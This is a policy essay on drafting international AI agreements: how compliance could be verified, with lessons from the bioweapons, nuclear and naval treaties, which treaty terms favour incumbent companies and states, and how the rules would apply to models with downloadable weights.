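Requiring each country to have a regulator independent of its government, as some drafters want, is unrealistic in China, where regulators answer to the Communist Party. It may also be unnecessary, since China's nuclear regulators are not independent either, yet they work alongside international inspectors. It may be better for an agreement to require technical competence and outside access.

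Koopmanschap and Barten do not consider how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. The treaty would have to distinguish a state that cheats from one that fails to notice domestic cheating, because the two call for different responses, but they can look identical from outside.

### The Shenzhen pledge on military AI

The pledge that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit illustrates the problem with capability promises that leaders make quickly. It concerns how armed forces use AI rather than how capable the AI is, but the two are equally hard to observe.

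No agreed text settles what Trump and Xi promised. In the interview AsiaOne reported, Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, and later that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. A drone that chooses its own target in a minor skirmish would break the first version of the promise but probably not the other two.

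"Involved" is also vague. It covers an officer who spends an hour examining a proposed strike and, arguably, one who approves 50 strikes in a minute.

Even a precisely worded agreement would be hard to check, because the same drone can wait for an officer's approval or act alone, and engineers can switch between the two with a software update. After an attack, the best evidence would be the attacker's own classified records, which the attacker could withhold or alter. The other side might have intercepted proof, but publishing it would reveal how they got it. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the pledge will work.

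The pledge may survive anyway, because each government has its own reasons to keep it. Generals do not want weapons that start a war without orders, whatever the enemy does. Bessent made a similar point when he said the two countries' competition in AI had nothing to do with it. But the generals' reason is weakest where machines react faster than people, as in missile defence. There, each side would be tempted to take humans out of the decision and would suspect the other of having done so.

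### The Biological Weapons Convention

Governments have already tried a sweeping ban with no inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, prohibits developing, producing or stockpiling biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. A party that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

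The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. Some of them later said they had assumed the United States was cheating too, although it had given up its own offensive programme in 1969.

The Soviet programme to produce anthrax for missiles and bombs breached the Biological Weapons Convention on any reading. The main problem was that outsiders could not see into the laboratories, and when evidence appeared they disagreed about it. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected the truth, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that believable. A senior scientist defected in 1989 and described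 the programme to British intelligence. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme had existed, and outside researchers who visited the city showed that the victims had been downwind of the site.

Confirming a breach that involved tens of thousands of people therefore took about 20 years. This is a reason to doubt that whistleblowers would expose a secret AI project quickly, although employees in an open society would find it easier to speak out.

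Germs are more like trained models than like chips, because a small sample is enough to grow more and lawful laboratories use much the same equipment as unlawful ones. An AI agreement that also covered data centers would give inspectors something larger to look for. A hurried agreement that only banned dangerous abilities would have the same verification weakness as the Biological Weapons Convention, and it would have to cover software, which changes much faster than anthrax.

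The Biological Weapons Convention made biological weapons illegitimate, and most of its members have probably complied. But most of them had little use for such weapons, whereas the two leading AI powers want better AI.

### Partial checks, and checks that come later

Imperfect checking can still discourage cheating. If a secret project has a 20 per cent chance of discovery each year, it has about a 67 per cent chance of being found within five years (1 − 0.8^5). Using several methods raises the odds further, as long as they do not all fail for the same reason. For example, a small, remote site is harder for satellites to see and has fewer employees who might talk.

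Whether those odds would deter anyone depends on what the cheat stands to gain. If p is the chance of discovery, G the gain from succeeding and L the loss from being caught, cheating does not pay when:

p × L > (1 − p) × G

If the gain from cheating equals the loss from being caught, any chance of discovery above 50 per cent is enough to deter it. If the gain is ten times the loss, the chance has to exceed 91 per cent. A government that expected superintelligence to give it lasting dominance would see the gain as very large, so partial checks would be least effective in the case that worries people most. They should work better against a company that wants a slightly better product or a government that wants a modest advantage.

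The penalty for a violation is as important as the inspections. Koopmanschap and Barten discuss detection but not what would happen after it. If the other parties would only issue a statement, the penalty is small and better satellites will not help much.

Defenders of a hurried agreement can also argue that strong checks sometimes come later. Inspectors under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty at first looked mainly at sites that governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War they discovered how much Iraq had hidden, and in 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency approved a protocol that gave them wider access in states that accepted it. This extension was easier because the inspectors already had an agency, a budget and a right to be in those countries.

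The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal system for verifying compliance. Its members negotiated for years over a protocol to add one, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put commercial and military secrets at risk. Companies and governments would very likely raise the same objections to verifying an AI agreement.

Scher and Thiergart think that good verification can also make an agreement possible in the first place. They identify several projects that have to start early, including secure processors for chips, data centers that rival governments both trust, and protection of model weights against theft. Governments could pay for all of these before any treaty exists. If a crisis came first, ministers could still require immediate declarations of chips and admit inspectors to the largest data centers, since neither depends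 on new technology. A promise about what the models in those data centers can do would have to wait for better tests or rest on trust.

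## Terms that protect the companies and states already ahead

An agreement that inspectors could enforce might still be unfair to some of its members, because the companies and governments with the most advanced AI would have the most influence over the text. A term counts as incumbent protection if it makes catching up harder for others than the agreement's purpose requires.

Terms have to be compared with the agreement's purpose because any cap on AI models preserves some of the leader's advantage. Nobody can overtake the leader by building a model above the cap, but capping models is the treaty's purpose, so this doesn't count as protecting the leader. A clause that favors the leader does count if drafters could remove or rewrite it without making anyone less safe.

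### A cap just above the best current model

Suppose a treaty caps AI at 180 points on a general index of ability when the leading company's best model scores 176. A close follower scores 168 and a newcomer 144, and each can improve by 12 points a year. The treaty also requires a licence to go above 156 points. Companies already past that level get one automatically. Others can apply only once they reach 156, and must then wait 18 months.

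| Company | Score at signing | Time to reach the cap, no licence needed | Time to reach the cap, licence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 176 | 4 months | 4 months |
| Close follower | 168 | 1 year | 1 year |
| Newcomer | 144 | 3 years | 4.5 years |

Under the cap alone, the leader loses its advantage over the follower within a year and over the newcomer within three years, but nobody can overtake it. The follower probably does best. The newcomer gets a fixed target, but investors who would fund years of losses in the hope of first place may not do so for a tie.

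The licence rule is different because it gives the leader and the follower another 18 months without the newcomer. If a proper safety review takes six months, the other 12 only protect the incumbents. Drafters could remove most of the delay by letting the newcomer apply on the day of signing. The newcomer would then reach 156 after a year and wait only six more months.

A compute cap would let the leader keep any advantage it has in training methods. If its methods are three times as efficient as a newcomer's, the leader could roughly match the newcomer's largest legal model with a third of the compute. Restrictions on research could make that advantage last.

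### Clauses that favour leading companies

The simplest term of this kind exempts models that already exist. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Their draft would let people keep using these models and limit only further training, but a newcomer could not train an equivalent from scratch. They explain that many of the weights are already public, so a ban on using them would not work.

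That reason does not apply to closed models, which their owners could switch off. Newcomers can build on public models, so the exemption mostly helps companies with strong closed models. A neutral version would hold old and new models to the same tests. It could also require owners of exempt closed models to sell competitors access on the same terms as other customers. Retiring the old models would be more even-handed, but millions of people would lose tools they rely on.

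Licences favour large companies because much of the cost is fixed. If a licence costs $5 million in audits and security work, it adds 1 per cent to the cost of a $500 million training run and doubles the cost of a $5 million one. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier models before release, points out that licensing can favour large companies without any lobbying, since companies that apply frequently tend to get faster approval with less evidence.

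Paperwork alone is probably a minor burden. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) cites an estimate that companies in the EU spend up to $35,000 a year on compliance, excluding certification. A treaty would require much more. Under MIRI's draft, anyone planning a training run above 10^22 FLOP would have to hand over all the training code and data for review and wait for inspectors to approve the run in person. Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could complete a run of that size in about a week.

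*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that regulators often exempt small companies from compliance costs. But a challenger loses the exemption just as it starts to compete with the leaders. Fees that rise with compute, publicly funded inspections and a deadline for decisions would favor the leaders less.

An agreement might also ban advanced development everywhere except in one authorised project. The policy paper behind Miotti and Wasil's 2023 treaty suggested a Multinational AGI Consortium exempt from the compute cap, although the treaty text does not mention it. Leading companies would gain because the project would need their engineers, and the host country would gain influence over it. The exemption also raises a safety objection, because it makes little difference who builds such a system if nobody knows how to build it safely.

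Scher and colleagues propose narrower exceptions, under which a technical body could authorise runs above the limit for uses such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations. Leaving out the single project is the most neutral option. If the agreement includes one, the project could recruit from every member country, share its safety findings with all of them and sell nothing.

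A limit based on one company's own test, such as OpenAI's perplexity figures, favours that company because it knows the test material and can prepare for it. The leading companies are already competing to propose rules. Landymore reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a "speed limit" on AI development the same day OpenAI called for limits on superintelligence. Public institutes in several countries could write the test instead and keep it secret from every company until the day it is used.

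The last mechanism is a chip allotment based on current holdings. Emissions trading schemes have often begun this way, with free permits for existing polluters. A company with no chips would receive nothing and would have to buy or rent from its competitors. The starting date would matter a great deal. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A rumour of talks could set off a rush to buy chips before that date. Governments could reduce existing holders' advantage by auctioning part of the total each year and reserving some for new companies.

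### Two classes of state in the nuclear treaty

Some treaties treat states unequally in their main text. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. These five promise not to pass nuclear weapons to anyone. All other members promise never to acquire them and accept inspections. In return, they get a share in peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from all parties to negotiate on disarmament in good faith.

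Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons required some cut-off date, but it did not require letting five countries keep their arsenals indefinitely. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty therefore protects those countries through its lack of a disarmament deadline, rather than through its cut-off date. The parties made the treaty permanent in 1995, which weakened the other members' bargaining position.

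The NPT still has 191 parties, so unequal terms evidently do not stop most countries from joining. Scher and colleagues say that people generally credit the treaty with limiting the number of nuclear states. But India, which objected to the treaty's two classes of members, never signed. Neither did Pakistan or Israel, and all three built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, left and built them too.

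MIRI's draft is more equal than the NPT in that the United States and China would obey the same training limits as everyone else, but it would give those two countries control over approvals. Any run above 10^22 FLOP, in any member country, would need written approval from inspectors representing both the United States and China, and either could refuse. The technical body would also share information about declared runs with those two governments. A French or Indian company would therefore need permission from the governments of its strongest competitors, and those governments would learn a good deal about its work. Inspectors from a wider group of countries, deciding on published grounds, could provide the same safety.

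Countries with no frontier developer would have little choice about joining. Only parties could own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised, so a country that refused would lose access to them. A country that joined would have no vote on the council, though the council could invite it to take part in debates. It would also not have to pay for the council, whose members would fund the regular budget.

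Many of these countries mainly want access to the technology, so the right to train a frontier model is worth little to them in the near future. Miotti and Wasil's treaty would commit its parties to work in good faith towards sharing the benefits of safe AI worldwide, which is about as vague as the NPT's promise on disarmament. A guaranteed amount of computing time at a published price would be worth more and easy to check.

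### Fixed ratios in the Washington Naval Treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons each of battleships and similar large warships, Japan to 315,000, and France and Italy to 175,000 each. Japan accepted a limit of 60 per cent of the American one partly because the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands.

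The treaty's purpose was to stop a building race, and equal limits could have done that too. The ratios roughly matched the existing fleets, so they look like incumbent protection, but the leaders gave up ships to get them. The text named the ships that each country had to scrap, including many that the United States had or was building.

In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, and the treaty's limits expired two years later. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, uses the episode to argue against any binding deal on AI. It says the countries that kept to the limits had planned their navies around restrictions Japan no longer recognised, so the treaty favoured the country willing to leave. It adds that if the United States limited its AI companies, other countries could use the time to catch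 up.

Resentment of the ratio was one reason for Japan's exit from the Washington naval treaty, but by then its government had also become far more militaristic and had already left the League of Nations. The episode is better evidence that a fixed ratio lasts only while the weaker party is content with it. The treaty's limits held for more than a decade, partly because a battleship takes years to build. At recent growth rates, the world's AI computing power would grow more than a thousandfold in six years, so one country's share could change much faster.

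### The gap between American and Chinese computing

A ratio based on current AI computing would be much harder for China to accept than 60 per cent was for Japan. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye used satellite images to work out how much heat the cooling equipment could remove, then inferred the power supply and estimated which Huawei chips were inside. Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power.

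Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Horinger site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now. Only two other Chinese sites that Epoch AI reviewed are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

One pair of buildings is a poor measure of two countries, and other measures give very different ratios. The table includes this comparison and three others. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) covers data center power, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers the performance of large AI systems, and *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) covers chip output.

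| Measure | United States | China | China as a share of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power of all data centers, 2026 | 56 GW | 24 GW | 43% |
| Share of world AI supercomputer performance, early 2025 | 75% | 15% | 20% |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger, November 2026 | 1.1 million H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 7% |
| Compute in chips produced, Nvidia and Huawei | 25 units | 1 unit | 4% |

Negotiators would argue over which row to use. China would prefer electrical power, which doesn't reflect that its chips do less work per watt, and the United States would prefer chips. The last row overstates the American position because Nvidia sells to customers around the world.

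China's holdings also depend on American decisions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exports of three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. Chinese negotiators would surely notice that an allotment based on holdings would make the effects of American export controls permanent.

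A cap on the size of each training run has the opposite effect. The table shows how long each site would take to finish a single run if all its chips worked on it at 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per H100-equivalent.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 4 days | 6 hours |
| 10^26 | 36 days | 3 days |
| 10^27 | About a year | 26 days |

With a limit of 10^25 FLOP per training run, both countries could train the largest legal model within a week, and the American site's greater size would matter mainly for running experiments and serving customers. With a limit of 10^27, the American site could train one in a month, while the Chinese site would need a year. A strict limit on training runs therefore narrows the gap between the United States and China, so R Street's worry about China catching up makes sense for that kind of clause. The worry doesn't make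 sense for a clause that sets each country's allotment by its existing holdings, because that preserves the gap.

### What haste adds, and what the EU's experience shows

Ministers in a hurry would have to ask the leading companies where to set the limit, and would struggle to check the answers. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that regulators mostly cannot make companies disclose their training data, model designs or safety tests in full. After an accident, the company whose model caused it might be the only one able to explain it.

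*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who rush to protect the public from a new technology risk regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to dominate the body that oversees it. It says the risk is greatest where technology changes fast and a few companies have most of the money and information.

The best evidence of industry influence comes from the EU's AI Act. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed duties for developers of general-purpose models, and the largest American companies began to lobby the Commission and national governments. According to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, senior Commission officials held 86 per cent of their meetings on AI that year with industry. Google's chief executive met three commissioners in one day. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate lobbying, says European start-ups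 also pressed for weaker rules. Wilkinson and colleagues say France and Germany weakened the requirements, citing competitiveness.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed a second round of changes in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compared the proposals with the industry's published positions. The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) reports that seven of the eight major changes closely matched industry positions, and attributes this partly to the Commission skipping consultations and impact assessments. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE says in *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) that it had led industry calls to simplify the AI Act since early 2025, and complains that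 artificial time pressure was distorting the debate. Negotiators agreed the part on AI in May 2026, and Amnesty International's *EU* statement urged lawmakers to reject it.

When a law matches a company's wishes, that does not prove the company caused it. The Commission may have wanted lighter rules anyway, to help European businesses. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested one route to regulatory capture, in which businesses overwhelm officials with technical material, and found little sign of it in 2,664 public comments on 40 American AI consultations. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than others did, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law.

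This is somewhat reassuring about open consultations, where critics can respond, but it is weak evidence about private meetings. Governments writing a treaty in three weeks would probably hold no public consultation.

Companies lobbying in Europe mostly asked for weaker rules for everyone, which helps challengers as well as incumbents. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that keep competitors out. The record is good evidence that companies can shape AI rules under pressure, but weak evidence that they would use that power to exclude rivals. Their incentives could change after a disaster, though. If a company knows a strict limit is coming, its best remaining option is a limit that burdens its rivals more.

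### The case for terms that suit the leaders

Some advantages for incumbents have a good safety reason. Five developers are easier to inspect than 50, and they hold fewer copies of dangerous models that could be stolen. If an agreement needs a small number of developers to achieve its purpose, a clause that keeps the number small does not count as protection under the definition. But this is not a reason to choose today's leaders, or to let them keep their places permanently. Governments could instead award a limited number of licences by competition every few years.

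Those already ahead may also bear the heaviest burden. A cap below the current frontier, as in MIRI's draft, would take away the United States' lead but barely affect a country with no advanced models. Companies have made some sacrifices without a treaty. Landymore reports that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. But six weeks is a small sacrifice compared with a halt of many years, and a leader loses less from slowing down if its rivals have to slow down too.

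The most practical defence of these terms is that the countries already ahead have to sign. Allotting chips by population would give the United States about 4 per cent of the world's total, compared with its 75 per cent share of supercomputer performance, and no American president would agree to that. Even an allotment halfway between the two would give it only about 40 per cent. An agreement that covers the countries that matter most will probably have to include some terms that favour them.

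Negotiators could still limit how long these advantages last. An exemption for existing models could end after three years, and chip allotments could start from current holdings and move each year towards a fairer formula. If the original agreement set these dates, the advantages would end without a new negotiation, in which those already ahead would have good reason to refuse to give them up.

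## Unclear rules for models with downloadable weights

Licences, caps and chip allotments all depend on someone controlling the model. The developer of an open-weight model has that control only until release. After that, thousands of people may have copies, which the developer cannot recall or switch off.

Draft agreements mostly forbid states to "develop" or "deploy" AI beyond some limit. Developing a model clearly includes training it. Deploying usually means putting a model to use, as a company does when it sells access to one. If a laboratory posts a model's weights online and never runs the model again, it could be argued either that the laboratory has deployed the model to everyone or that it hasn't deployed it at all. If the agreement left "deploy" undefined, each government would choose the reading that suited it.

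### Five things people do with a model

Suppose a laboratory in Hangzhou trains a model and uploads the weights to Hugging Face, an American hosting site. A start-up in Toronto downloads them and trains the model further on medical records. A hospital in São Paulo then runs the result on its own server. An agreement could regulate any of these five acts, which involve four countries.

| Act | Who does it | What a government can do about it |
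|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers with large clusters | Count the chips and monitor them |
| Publishing | The developer, or anyone else with a copy | Forbid it beforehand |
| Hosting | Download sites and their mirrors | Order a site to remove the file |
| Modifying | Anyone with a copy and some chips | Monitor large training runs |
| Running | Anyone with a copy and a few chips | Monitor large data centers |

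After a developer publishes a model's weights, no single decision covers every copy. Many copies are then modified. Hugging Face has more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, according to *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Some of the companies modifying these models are large. The American coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, as Slashdot noted in July 2026.

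### One short clause and five hard cases

A hurried agreement might contain the sentence "No party shall deploy a system above the limit", with the limit set at 10^25 FLOP of training compute. The parties are states, but models are mostly published by companies, so the clause should at least require states to stop others from deploying such systems. Even with that correction, lawyers could argue either side of how the clause applies to models with downloadable weights.

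| Case | Why it might be a breach | Why it might be lawful |
|---|---|---|
| A model above the limit, published before signature | People are still running it | Its developer deployed it before the clause applied |
| A model published below the limit and later improved by someone else | The improved model is above the limit | Neither training run was above the limit |
| A model trained in a member state and hosted elsewhere | A member state let the weights leave | The server is outside every member's control |
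| A model distilled from a closed one | Its abilities come from a model above the limit | Its own training used far less compute |
| A model released in part | Others can supply what is missing | An incomplete model is not a system |

Models released before the agreement is signed cause problems under either definition of deployment. If running a model counts as deploying it, every member state is in breach on the first day, because it could not find all the copies on its territory. If only the original release counts, any model a developer publishes before the signing, even the night before, stays legal permanently.

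Suppose a developer publishes a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and a company in another country trains it with a further 3 × 10^24. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 exceeds the limit, but each company can truthfully report that its own training stayed below it. Their governments could each fairly argue that the other was responsible.

Responsibility for the model hosted elsewhere depends largely on who uploaded the file. If the developer's staff uploaded it from a member state, most lawyers would probably blame that state. They might not if a foreign partner had legally received a copy and posted it a month later.

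Someone who cares about danger would count a distilled model as above the limit, and someone who reads the number literally would not.

A model described as "open" may be only partly released. Some developers publish the code, training data and weights, as the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission explains, and others publish only the weights. A developer might also release the base model but withhold the version trained with reinforcement learning. Engineers can also publish an adapter, a small file of changes that works only when combined with a model the user already has. An adapter takes little compute to train but could turn a legal model into a forbidden one.

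### Why governments might prefer to leave it vague

Negotiators could settle most of these questions in a page, but they might choose not to, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and many of the businesses that use them are American.

In November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two House committees, reported on a seven-month investigation of this dependence (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They concluded that American companies choose Chinese models because these are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. They found no American open-weight model that competes at the same price and performance.

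Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on US servers, and they help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The delivery company DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, and estimates that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months. Both companies told the committees that they had paid nothing to the Chinese developers, so an inspector who looked for these models in sales records would miss them.

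The two chairs are not neutral. In the headline of their press release, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), they accuse China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. Chinese industry experts quoted in Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) called the inquiry politically driven. The figures on use are more reliable than the claim of addiction because they come from the companies.

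Garbarino and Moolenaar's 12 recommendations call for keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and for building American open-weight models to compete with them (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The restrictions apply to running a model, which Congress can control in the United States, but Congress has no power over what a laboratory in Hangzhou publishes.

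A treaty could cover publishing, but the American and Chinese governments would see such a clause differently. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". A ban on publishing would undermine that strategy while leaving American companies free to sell access to closed models. A ban on running models above the limit might force American businesses to replace software they depend on. Leaving "deploy" undefined lets both governments sign without arguing over either ban.

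China's position may be shifting. The House Homeland Security Committee's report mentions that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, and that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. If Beijing already wants to keep its best weights at home, it might accept a limit on publishing them.

The two countries also disagree about how Chinese models became so good. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, of copying American models by distillation. The agencies say the companies have extracted billions of tokens since late 2024, used proxies to get around geographic restrictions and broken the American developers' terms of use. They believe the Chinese government probably knew about it.

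China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, but was willing to discuss AI.

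Both governments accept distillation as a legitimate technique. The NSA, CISA and FBI object to its scale and to the way the companies got access. This objection hardly matters for a safety agreement, because a distilled model is equally dangerous whether its developer paid for the outputs or stole them. Negotiators could leave the dispute about theft to trade officials. If they tried to settle it in the clause on open weights, they would probably run out of time for both the dispute and the clause.

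### How existing texts deal with open weights

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules for these models. It clearly counts offering a model as a free download as placing it on the market. A developer that publishes the weights and lets anyone use, change and share the model doesn't have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but it still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

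The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", so developers of open and closed models above the Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold have the same duties. Some of these duties are hard to carry out once the weights are public. A developer can assess a model before release, but it can't fix a fault in copies it does not control.

Whether a model qualifies as open depends on its licence. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a developer loses the exemption if it requires large commercial users to get a separate licence, as some Chinese developers now do. That requirement doesn't change the damage a criminal could do with the weights.

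Under the guidelines, anyone who trains a model further becomes the provider of the modified version, and so responsible for it, if the extra training uses more than a third of the original compute. In the example above, the threshold would be about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so the company that added 3 × 10^24 would be responsible.

This rule spares small companies from being held responsible for a model they barely changed, but it leaves a large gap. Pistillo and Villalobos found that fine-tuning with less than a tenth of the original compute can make a big difference on narrow tasks. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less compute and costs a few thousand dollars, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's report. If an hour on an H100 chip costs $2.50, $5,000 pays for about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly 1/900 of the threshold in the example.

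Two American texts were simpler. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down the copies of a model that they controlled. This was fair to developers but left every other copy unregulated. A federal export rule of January 2025 would have required a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to many foreign customers, but it exempted published weights. A company would therefore have needed permission to give a model to a single foreign bank but could have published the weights worldwide without it. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025.

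MIRI's draft contains little about publishing model weights. Article I forbids states to "develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy" superintelligence. Scher and colleagues define 20 terms in Article II, but not "deploy". Article XII allows states to respond to the development or deployment of superintelligence with sabotage or, as a last resort, military force. If a company published a model that another government considered as dangerous as superintelligence, the legality of an attack might depend on whether publishing counts as deployment.

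For less extreme models, Scher and colleagues rely on the draft's training limits, including its cap of 10^23 FLOP on further training of older models. The definition of a training run doesn't specify whether runs by different people are counted together. Ten enthusiasts could train the same model in turn, each using just under the 10^22 FLOP at which reporting starts, and almost reach the cap without filing a report.

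None of the articles on training and chips mentions publishing or hosting weights. If nobody may train a model above 10^24 FLOP, there will be no new ones to publish, but companies already have closed models trained with more than that. Since publishing involves no training, those articles would allow a company to publish its strongest existing model the day after the agreement took effect.

MIRI's earlier *Tentative Draft*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, comes closer to covering downloadable weights. It forbids states from sharing banned research, including by "hosting" or "publishing" it. This research is mostly about better methods for building AI, and weights are a product of those methods, so a developer could argue that the ban does not apply to them. An inspector could reply that anyone who downloads the weights can also study the model's design.

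### A release cannot be undone

Governments can correct a bad compute limit later, and the correction will apply to the next training run, but a correction to the rules on publishing model weights would come too late for every model already released. Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including the release of a catastrophically dangerous model.

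Controls on chips are much less useful once a model's weights have been released. Barnett points out that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, so 13 H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, can hold one. MIRI's draft leaves groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, so such a model could run undetected even if inspectors watched every declared data center.

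A group with 16 chips could run only a limited amount of work at a time, which would hamper a fraud aimed at millions of people but not a careful attack on one power station. To prevent such an attack as well, governments would have to monitor far smaller groups of chips, which Barnett thinks may be prohibitively difficult. A leak to a few people is somewhat easier to contain than a public release, because the authorities might reach those people before they spread the weights. Even then, nobody could easily confirm that there were no other copies.

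Dangerous abilities can become public within months. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The report came from a competitor, but the US standards agency NIST also found Zhipu's model to be the most capable open-weight model yet for cyberattacks. If ministers had signed an agreement in April and left open weights for a meeting the following spring, Zhipu's model would have been released before they met.

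Negotiations could lead developers to release weights sooner, because a developer that expected a ban would have a reason to publish before it took effect, especially if the agreement was likely to exempt models that were already public. Governments could reduce this risk by asking developers to withhold the weights of new models above a certain size as soon as talks began.

### For and against open release

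Open weights have large benefits. Companies and universities that could not afford to train a frontier model can adapt one for their own needs, and no foreign supplier can cut them off. They can also keep their data on their own machines. IANS reports that the two House committees accept that running Chinese models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China.

Open weights also allow scrutiny. Ivanov could test the idea of a perplexity limit on open-weight models without asking permission, whereas METR had to assess Anthropic's unreleased models without trying them. Publishing weights spreads control of the technology, while restricting publication would strengthen the companies that sell closed models.

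Despite their alarm, Garbarino and Moolenaar want American open-weight models and do not oppose open weights as such. According to a committee aide quoted by Slashdot, one of their concerns is that defenders against cyberattacks should not have to choose between expensive or restricted American models and cheap Chinese ones.

The case against open release is that attackers get the same access as everyone else, and the developer can't take it away. Within a few days in September and October 2026, hackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Criminals misuse closed models too, but the developer can close their accounts once it notices. An American open-weight model would have the same weakness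 as a Chinese one.

Nearly all open models bring benefits and very few pose a risk of catastrophe, so a total ban on publishing would give up a great deal for little extra safety. But nobody can be sure in advance which models are dangerous, and published weights cannot be recalled. This is a good reason to require tests before release, at least for the most capable models.

### What a clear clause would have to decide

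A usable clause could be short. It might read:

*No party shall publish the weights of a model above the limit, or any part that makes such a model usable, or allow anyone under its jurisdiction to do so. A model's compute includes the compute used to train any model it was built from. Parties shall have weights published in breach removed from hosts on their territory. Anyone may run an unmodified model published before the date of signature.*

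This wording settles four of the five cases:

- **Older models** stay legal to run, but anyone who trains one further and publishes the result has to count the total compute.
- **Improved models** are the responsibility of whoever publishes the improved version, and of that person's government.
- **Models hosted elsewhere** are a breach by the state that let the weights out. Other members must remove copies from their own servers, although a host outside the agreement could keep one.
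- **Partial releases**, including adapters, count if they give people a usable model above the limit.

Distilled models would still get through, since their own training takes little compute and their developers may not admit where the training data came from. Catching them would require testing what they can do. Such tests have all the weaknesses of other capability tests, but developers would have less reason to resist them. Companies resist outside testing mainly to protect their weights, and these developers are about to publish theirs. Testers could have a developer's whole model for a month. They should also remove its safeguards and fine-tune it for dangerous tasks before they test it, because somebody else will do so after the release.

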